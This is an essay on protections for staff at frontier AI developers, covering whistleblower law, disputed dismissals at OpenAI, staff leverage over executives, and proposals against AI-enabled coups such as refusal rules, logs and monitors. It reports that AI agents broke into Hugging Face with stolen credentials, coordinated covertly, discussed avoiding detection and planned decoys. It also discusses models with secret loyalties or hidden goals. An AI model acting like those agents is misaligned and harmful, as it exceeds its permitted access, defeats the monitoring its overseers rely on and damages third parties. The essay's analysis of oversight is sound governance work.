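California's SB 53 is the most specific American law on the subject. Its protections for staff have been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That includes a safety tester but may not include a product engineer who discovers the same danger. Contractors are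 not covered because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Employees outside the definition can still rely on an older state law that protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Employees can also report a breach of the state's transparency rules for AI developers, which require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. This second protection may prove more useful, since it's much easier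 to show that a promised test never took place than that 50 people might die, but it covers less if the company's framework promises less.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Every month, they must tell the person who made a report what they have done about it. Every quarter, they must share reports with officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, but they don't require anyone to act on it.

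An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, a judge can order the company to stop retaliating, and must consider whether its conduct is deterring other staff from raising concerns. If she wins, the company may have to pay her lawyers' fees. The state's fines of up to $1 million cover breaches of the transparency rules but not retaliation, so enforcing the retaliation rules is largely left to the employee.

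European law is broader. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Companies with 50 or more workers must confirm that they have received a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened an online channel for this in November 2025. Someone who goes public is protected if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment. However, the directive works through member states' national laws, so it is probably of little use to an engineer in San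 Francisco.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in American law. It would cover contractors, protect reports of serious dangers that break no law, and offer reinstatement and double back pay. For now, staff at publicly traded companies have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when they report that the company is misleading investors. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026, but it covers reports about a danger only if they can describe the danger as something shareholders should have been told about.

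### What developers promise

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It provides a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. xAI wrote in 2025 that its staff could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Google has relied mainly on a general code of conduct that invites reports and forbids retaliation.

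Anthropic's non-disparagement promise goes furthest because it protects what people say publicly after they leave. OpenAI's policy is more useful to someone who wants to know whom to call. None of these companies is known to publish how many safety reports it receives, how long it takes to answer them, or how many of the people who made them still work there a year later. Those numbers would be more useful for judging a policy than its wording is.

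### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI adopted its policy after the news site Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, said he gave up his equity to remain free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He valued the equity at about $1.7 million.

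Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause. But the threat of losing equity can silence people even if it is never carried out, and the public can't know what former employees would have said. In July, whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of using illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, as Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports.

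On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes its main demand as the ability to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. The signatories wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism about risk, to welcome open criticism, and to set up a channel for reporting concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 later created part of the reporting channel, but it left out the independent body and any protection for going public.

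In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo at OpenAI about the danger that China would steal the company's technology. He shared it with some board members after a hacker had broken into the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes him linking his dismissal to his warning to the board, a link OpenAI denied.

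He says the company gave a different reason. He had sent a document about safety planning to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive, and OpenAI decided that it still contained confidential information. He said that sharing documents this way was normal practice at the time. No independent party ever ruled on whether he had leaked a secret or consulted colleagues in his field.

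### The warning before the attack on Hugging Face

Frenkel and colleagues first reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that members of Congress later said the warning came months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

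In July, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, in an attack that lasted more than two days. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the agents set up their own message board, discussed how to avoid detection, and planned for some to act as decoys.

The reply, as reported, addressed the schedule and not whether the two employees were right. Hindsight can make us judge the executives too harshly, since they presumably hear many warnings about things that never happen, and the employees could hardly have predicted this particular attack. Still, in October OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped, though it somewhat overstates how well the monitors work, because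 their designers already knew what had happened.

The two employees did speak up, but nobody was required to answer them, so protection from retaliation would not have been enough. A developer could require executives to reply in writing, within a week, to any warning about a dangerous test, explain why they accept or reject the warning, and send a copy to the board's safety committee. Executives may well reconsider if they have to sign a statement such as "we will run this test without monitoring".

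It's also uncertain whether SB 53 covered the warning. The attack is not known to have killed anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the employees would have needed good reason to expect something far worse. They would have had a stronger claim under the transparency rules, which forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under constant oversight. Anyone who knew this was untrue might have had a breach to report.

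OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, and he and 19 other House Democrats complained about the omission in October. In his lawsuit, Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that every major developer has found similar problems, and that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has tested the allegations. The public doesn't know whether the board heard about the warnings before July.

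### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute grew out of a technical question about "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out and that people can read for signs of misconduct. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning. In the summer of 2026 they worried that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

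The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared it with Greenblatt, leaving out company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

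Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

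The researchers say they never received a written explanation for their firing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told only that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once.

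On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had followed the company's mission and the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers keep talking openly to the wider safety field, and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi.

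OpenAI has consistently denied that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, described a pattern of misconduct in handling confidential research. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and had supported the three researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

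Each side has a reasonable case. A company may fairly forbid staff to discuss its most valuable designs on an app that deletes messages, because investigators can't check what they said. Employers also often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. But the three were among OpenAI's most outspoken safety researchers, their job involved talking to outsiders, and Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

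Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues break, and OpenAI may have enforced it against them because it found them troublesome. To find out, someone would have to compare their treatment with that of product engineers who made similar mistakes. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks they mishandled, who received it, which rule they broke, or whether anyone outside management reviewed the evidence.

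The House Democrats asked for most of this on 29 October. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but no answer is publicly known. OpenAI might have to provide more in court. If the researchers could show that protected reports to their superiors contributed to the dismissals, SB 53 would require the company to prove that it had a sufficient independent reason. Their conversations with Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports, since he was neither an official nor a colleague with authority to investigate.

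Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they affect the staff who remain. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. For example, an employee with $9 million in unvested shares who once put the chance of being dismissed for an awkward report at 5% would have faced an expected loss of $450,000. If she now puts the chance at 20%, her expected loss is $1.8 million. She would still report something she thought might kill people, but she might not report an odd result that could mean nothing, even though such results are often the earliest warning a company gets.

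### Sharing facts with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators increasingly help developers check their models, and they need to hear from staff. A week after the researchers' letter, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

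Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. This rule makes sharing the default and lists the exceptions, which is far better than leaving employees to guess. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research is more cautious and requires confirmation of what employees say. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company hold back a true statement that Apollo cannot otherwise check.

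Neither arrangement fully solves the problem behind the October dismissals. The researchers were worried about model architecture, which staff may not share with METR under Anthropic's rule. Architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets and may also determine whether anyone can still read a model's reasoning. One solution is to let two or three evaluators examine the design on the company's premises and publish only their answer to an agreed question, such as whether the new model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read than the old one did.

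Somebody also has to decide the unclear cases. A product executive has an interest in secrecy. A researcher who decides alone may misjudge what a rival could learn from a harmless-looking paragraph, and Finer didn't trust well-meaning experts to police themselves. A better choice would be an officer who reports to the board's safety committee and must answer within two working days. If the researcher follows the officer's written answer, the company should not be able to dismiss her for it.

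Staff also need an approved messaging channel that keeps a record. If management can read everything in it, staff won't use it to report on management, so the evaluator and the board committee should control access to the messages. The company could then ban disappearing messages for this work, and staff would still have a way to get help.

### Who reviews a dismissal

The same executives can currently investigate a safety researcher, decide that she broke a rule, dismiss her and choose how much to disclose. A court can review these decisions afterwards, but a lawsuit may take years, and by then her colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions about her dismissal.

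A developer could agree to let an outsider, such as a retired judge, review the dismissal of anyone who works on safety or has recently reported a danger. The board and the staff would choose the reviewer together for a fixed term. The company could cut off the employee's access immediately, in case she really had stolen something, but it would keep paying her and her shares would continue to vest. She would get the reasons in writing, with secrets removed if necessary. The reviewer would see all the evidence in confidence and ask whether the company would have dismissed a product engineer for the same conduct. A decision within 30 days would come soon enough to matter to the remaining staff.

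Some employees would abuse this by reporting a trivial danger when they expected to lose their jobs. The judge could deal with most of these cases quickly, because a company with a real reason for a dismissal usually has records of it from before the report. Getting executives to accept a ruling against them would be harder. OpenAI could show that it would accept one by offering Wang, Korbak and Balesni such a review now and publishing only the judge's conclusion.

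## Checks on executives, and what changes when AI replaces staff

An outside judge can help a researcher who has already fallen out with management. It is harder to help an engineer whose chief executive has just told her to do something harmful, because most internal controls pass information and decisions up to the executives. She refuses only if her moral objection to the act (k) outweighs what she would lose by refusing (r). Executives control her pay, her promotion and much of her equity, so anything that lowers r has to come mostly from outside the executive team.

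### What makes refusal affordable

Another job offer is the simplest thing that helps an employee refuse an order. Suppose an engineer would give up at most $4 million to avoid carrying out an order she objects to. She will obey if refusing means losing $9 million in unvested shares. But if a rival would hire her and give her $7 million in new shares, refusing costs her only $2 million, so she refuses. She gets such offers only if her skills are scarce, which also makes her employer hesitate to dismiss her.

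Savings help too, because a person who has already sold some shares worries less about losing the rest. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold shares worth $6.6 billion, according to the news site Parameter. They sold about $11 million each on average, and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. Most recent hires have no such savings, and recent hires are the majority at a fast-growing company.

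Staff can also refuse together. Suppose the company would certainly dismiss a lone refuser but can't spare more than 20 people. If 100 people refuse and it dismisses 20 at random, each has a 20% chance of losing $9 million, an expected loss of $1.8 million. In a group of 30, the expected loss is $6 million. The engineer will therefore join only a group of at least 46. Her colleagues probably reason the same way, so a protest that most of them support may never start. They could avoid this with a pledge that takes effect only when 46 people have signed.

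Staff have the same power in numbers whatever their cause, so they can also use it to protect an executive from the people who are supposed to oversee him.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led internal complaints about Altman's honesty and his handling of safety that helped bring about the dismissal.

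Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered Altman a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote in a letter quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. They added that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever and Murati also signed, Fortune (2023) reported.

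Altman returned on 22 November, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, as Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

One reading of these events is that staff hold real power. In five days, 770 employees overturned a decision by the board, which had full legal authority over the company, because OpenAI was worth little without them. Staff who can get a chief executive reinstated could perhaps also force one out.

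A less flattering reading is that people with money and loyalty at stake defeated a check that existed to protect the public. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put in doubt an upcoming sale of staff shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's promise removed most of the risk of leaving. Once nearly everyone had signed, not signing was probably riskier for many employees than signing, since Altman could easily have found out who the other 23 were.

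Money and the protection of signing alongside many colleagues explain how quickly the letter spread, but the signatories may also have had unselfish reasons. The directors told staff very little about why they had removed Altman, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said it was not over any specific disagreement about safety. An employee who cared only about the mission might reasonably have feared that OpenAI would collapse and that its researchers would end up at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them.

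The staff were pushing for what their chief executive and largest investor wanted, which also protected the value of their own shares. Staff who refused a harmful order from a popular chief executive would be opposing both the chief executive and the investor, and putting the value of their shares at risk.

### Letters about military work

Google and OpenAI staff had less support from their executives in February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees of the two companies signed an open letter supporting those limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives a later count of 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The signatories wrote that the government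 was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in".

Anthropic's negotiations failed, and within hours Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, he had been negotiating it while saying publicly that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. The letter did not prevent the deal, though it may have influenced the terms. The 93 signatories were at most about 2% of OpenAI's staff.

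Protest has worked better when more people joined. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, so even a successful protest may constrain executives for only a few years.

### The petition to pace AI development

Staff of rival AI companies acted together on a larger scale on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

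The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of names that day, when it had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts and a slightly later list, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

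Signing took little courage at some of these companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and both companies endorsed the petition. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* reports that Google offered only a general statement about developing AI safely. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. Jasmine Wang signed under her own name, and OpenAI dismissed her about two months later. Nothing suggests that the two are connected, but signing the same petition as company leaders does not protect an employee in a later dispute.

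The petition is therefore good evidence of what many staff believe, but because the signatories did not promise to refuse anything, it is weak evidence that they would resist an executive. It may still make resistance easier, since an engineer who will refuse an order only if 45 others do so needs to know that they share her worry. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to help establish common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate.

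The government has not publicly taken up their request. In September Amodei went further by calling for slower development, and Altman agreed. President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 29 September technology leaders met at the White House and signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*.

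Sacks was right that an executive who signed the petition could immediately slow down his own company, but the petition was about the whole frontier, and a company that stops alone can't stop its rivals. Amodei did promise one step Anthropic could take alone, embedding outside evaluators, and METR's staff started working there the following month.

### Many hands

Staff have power over executives only as long as executives need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could end this need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all these jobs without refusing orders, so a small group or even one person could seize control of a state. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about heads of state,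 military officials and the leaders of AI developers. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and the models of 2025 had not reached that level.

Suppose that a plot needs 100 people, and that each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none of them does is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If AI that never refuses takes over 95 of the 100 jobs, the chance that none of the five remaining people refuses rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A single refusal might not stop the plot, but the person who refused would be a witness to it.

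Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. In one, AI workers are openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. For example, a developer trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits, but managers reply that these would reduce productivity. The system will carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, although nobody who designed it was planning a coup.

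Another route is a secret loyalty, where a model seems to serve everyone but covertly works for one person. A chief executive with a workforce of AI researchers could tell them to build this loyalty into the next model without any other human knowing. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, until an army or a government relied on later models that shared it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. In 2025 the deception was crude, and producing it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed the effort.

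The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people use the best AI and everyone else has something much weaker. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2. An executive might restrict access for sincere reasons, such as fear of spies. The short access lists that protect model weights from thieves also reduce the number of people who can see what an executive does with the models.

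There are good reasons to doubt that a coup would be so easy. Several developers have models of similar ability, and a rival's AI might expose the plot. A plotter would also have to trust AI he may not fully control. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they think safeguards could make the risk very low.

Human staff are also easy to overrate as a check. Most people obey most orders, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive within a weekend. How much is lost by replacing staff with AI depends on whether the AI would obey a harmful order more readily than they would, which developers can partly influence.

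### Models at work before release

Developers have exclusive access to their new models at first, and put them to work internally before the public can use them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report co-written by Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. They expect that companies will never release some of their best models. They worry that a model doing AI research might secretly pursue goals of its own, and that a company might gain enough power to threaten democracy before outsiders noticed.

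They want developers to test models for such scheming before staff start using them, and to grant access in tiers according to need. A dedicated team would monitor internal use, and an oversight board would supervise the decisions. Government agencies and cleared staff would learn what the models can do, and companies and governments would prepare together for emergencies. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a safety review before internal use, which covers part of this. But if the executives choose the members of the oversight board, it will be no more independent than OpenAI's advisory group.

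The law gives outsiders only a limited view. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the California and New York laws cover internal use, but that regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. At nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

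### Fewer witnesses and weaker refusers

AI already does a large share of developers' own work, including writing 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's targets of an automated research intern by that same month and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the consultancy SmarterX, a doubling of the rate of progress would meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

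People still make most of the decisions about what to build, and Anthropic has kept hiring quickly. But when AI writes the code, a company can have more staff and still have fewer people who would notice if a safeguard were switched off. An engineer who writes a safeguard herself knows exactly what it does. If she only approves AI-written code, and there is far more of it, she may miss the line that disables the safeguard.

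Automation also makes it riskier for employees to refuse orders. Suppose an order is worth $10 million to the company, and losing the engineer who refuses it would cause delays costing $20 million. The company gives in. If AI can take over her work at a cost of $1 million, the company dismisses her instead. Rivals also have less reason to hire her, so she loses her bargaining power and her other job offers at about the same time. She keeps her savings, which may grow if automation raises the share price.

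Replacing staff with AI can make secret orders harder to give. An executive can ask a trusted engineer for a favour in person and leave no record. Instructions to an AI system can be logged, though whether this helps depends on who controls the log.

### Training models to refuse

Davidson and colleagues want developers to put rules against coups into the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Under these rules, models would follow the law and refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, get around the developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in a model. A model has no income or shares to lose, so the usual threats against staff would not work on it.

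Such a model could be quite a good check. If it refused 90% of plots, it would stop slightly more than 100 people who each had a 2% chance of refusing or reporting. But an executive can reword the request and try again, while people would remember being asked. If each new wording independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 41% of the time. Copies of a model also share its blind spots, so when one copy accepts a request, the others probably will too.

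Executives can also retrain a model to remove its objections, which they can't do with an employee. Staff already use helpful-only versions that comply with almost any request, and Davidson and colleagues note that technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research. Rules about which orders a model should refuse are also hard to apply when each step of a plot looks legal, or when courts and officials disagree about the law. A model that refused every doubtful order would be useless for much legitimate work, which would give executives a good excuse to remove the rule.

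Auditors can look for secret loyalties, but they need a lot of access. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The team that could only query the model failed, while every team with access to its training data succeeded. This is encouraging, but a chief executive with better AI than the auditors could hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid their objective.

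### Logs that outsiders can read

Developers could also record how everyone, including executives, uses their internal models, and let outsiders see the records. Davidson and colleagues propose that independent auditors, legislators from all major parties and a significant number of employees should see who uses the AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. They also propose having models alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

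Reading logs afterwards works best against a plot that takes many steps. It does little if one bad response is enough to do the damage, as it might be in a weapons system. Companies may also prefer to keep fewer records, because courts can demand them as evidence, so the law would have to require logging. Quarterly summaries of the kind California requires would be much too infrequent. If three years' worth of progress can happen in four months, a regulator might receive only one report in that time.

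No person can read millions of records, so AI would have to do most of the reading. If that AI came from the same developer, it might share the secret loyalty it was looking for. An evaluator could use a rival's model instead, provided the model ran on machines the rival could not monitor.

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to check. A developer could send an outside evaluator weekly usage figures for each project and the total for its data centres. A secret project that used 5% of the chips would appear as a gap between the total and the sum of the project figures, unless someone had hidden it under another project's name. The evaluator would need to visit a few projects at random to catch that.

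### Limits on acting alone

Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Separate teams would write a model's rules, turn them into training data and train the model, and several people would review all the code. The company would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and keep copies in several safe places, so that anyone could later compare fingerprints to check whether the model had been changed.

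These measures restore some of the need for many people's cooperation, but adding approvers is not enough. If ten people must approve a harmful change and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is only 18%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 89%. A developer should therefore choose approvers who understand the change and whom the chief executive can't dismiss, even if there are only a few of them. It should also keep such people on even when AI could do their work more cheaply.

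A determined chief executive could still abolish the approvals, and Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of their safeguards. But they argue that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that contracts and laws are harder to change because someone else has to agree. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not keep him out, so anyone whose approval a chief executive needs must also have allies among the staff and be able to explain a decision to them.

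The government could hold the power to object, but Davidson and colleagues fear that heads of state might also attempt a coup. If the president were the only guardrail, as Trump suggested, there would be no check on the president. Dividing the power among a regulator, legislators from more than one party and an independent auditor would be safer. This would be slow, so it should apply only to a few decisions, such as removing a model's safeguards or giving one office exclusive use of the most capable system.

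Developers could test these limits before they need them. Davidson and colleagues propose that a team of testers try to obtain a model without safeguards and to plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible. The testers should have the chief executive's permissions, and only an outside evaluator should know the date. The evaluator would then publish whether the testers succeeded and how many employees noticed. If that number fell from one year to the next, the company would know that fewer employees were in a position to notice this kind of misuse.

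## How far the comparison with civil services holds

Many of the safeguards suggested for AI developers, such as entrance exams and protected reviewers, come from government. Whether they would work in a company depends on how similar the two kinds of organisation are.

### The case for the comparison

States also give great power to unelected experts. A central banker can put thousands of people out of work by raising interest rates, and a tax inspector can read a stranger's bank statements. Many of these officials could misuse their power and don't, although few of them are unusually virtuous. Their employers chose them for their ability, taught them the norms of the service and had several other bodies check their work. Countries that hire officials on merit also tend to have less corruption. If these methods can keep tax officials honest, they should also work at a company with a few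 thousand engineers.

The German sociologist Max Weber partly supports this argument. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that the principle of hierarchy is the same in states, churches, parties and private firms, and that an authority's bureaucratic character does not depend on whether it is called "private" or "public".

### Weber's official

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber listed the criteria that define an official in the purest case, though he didn't expect any real organisation to meet them all. Staff at AI developers meet about half of them.

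| Weber's official | Staff of a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|
| Obeys the rules of an office, and only within its limits | Obey managers, whose powers the executives can redefine |
| Has a place in a clear hierarchy | The same |
| Has fixed duties | Duties change from project to project |
| Takes the job by free contract and can resign | The same, often with other offers |
| Qualifies through exams or diplomas | Work tests, interviews and referrals |
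| Gets a fixed salary, usually with a pension | Salary plus shares that may be worth far more |
| Has no other main occupation | True of employees, less so of contractors |
| Expects a career in the service | Frequent moves between rivals |
| Owns neither the post nor the equipment | Many own part of the company |
| Works under strict discipline and control | Wide monitoring of staff, much less of executives |

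Share ownership is one of the most important differences. An official on a fixed salary earns the same whichever way she decides a case, whereas a safety tester with $9 million in company shares may lose money by reporting a flaw.

AI developers also differ from civil services in who leads them. Weber noticed that the head of a bureaucracy is never purely an official. A minister gets the post through politics, while an entrepreneur owns his position much as a monarch owns a throne. Anthropic's founders fit the description of the entrepreneur well, since their special share controls just over half of the votes on most matters.

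Weber also distinguished legal authority, where people obey impersonal rules, from charismatic authority, where they obey a leader they personally trust. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, as it had the legal right to do, and almost all of the company's employees demanded his return. They also had money at stake, but they behaved more like followers of a charismatic leader than like Weber's officials.

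### What a company lacks

Staff at an AI developer can't trace their powers back to an election, as an official can through a minister or a statute, and the companies don't claim otherwise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic governments, and not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI. Finer could tell a British official to obey Parliament, but until governments set those rules, it is unclear whose wishes an engineer should follow when she and her chief executive disagree about what a model should value.

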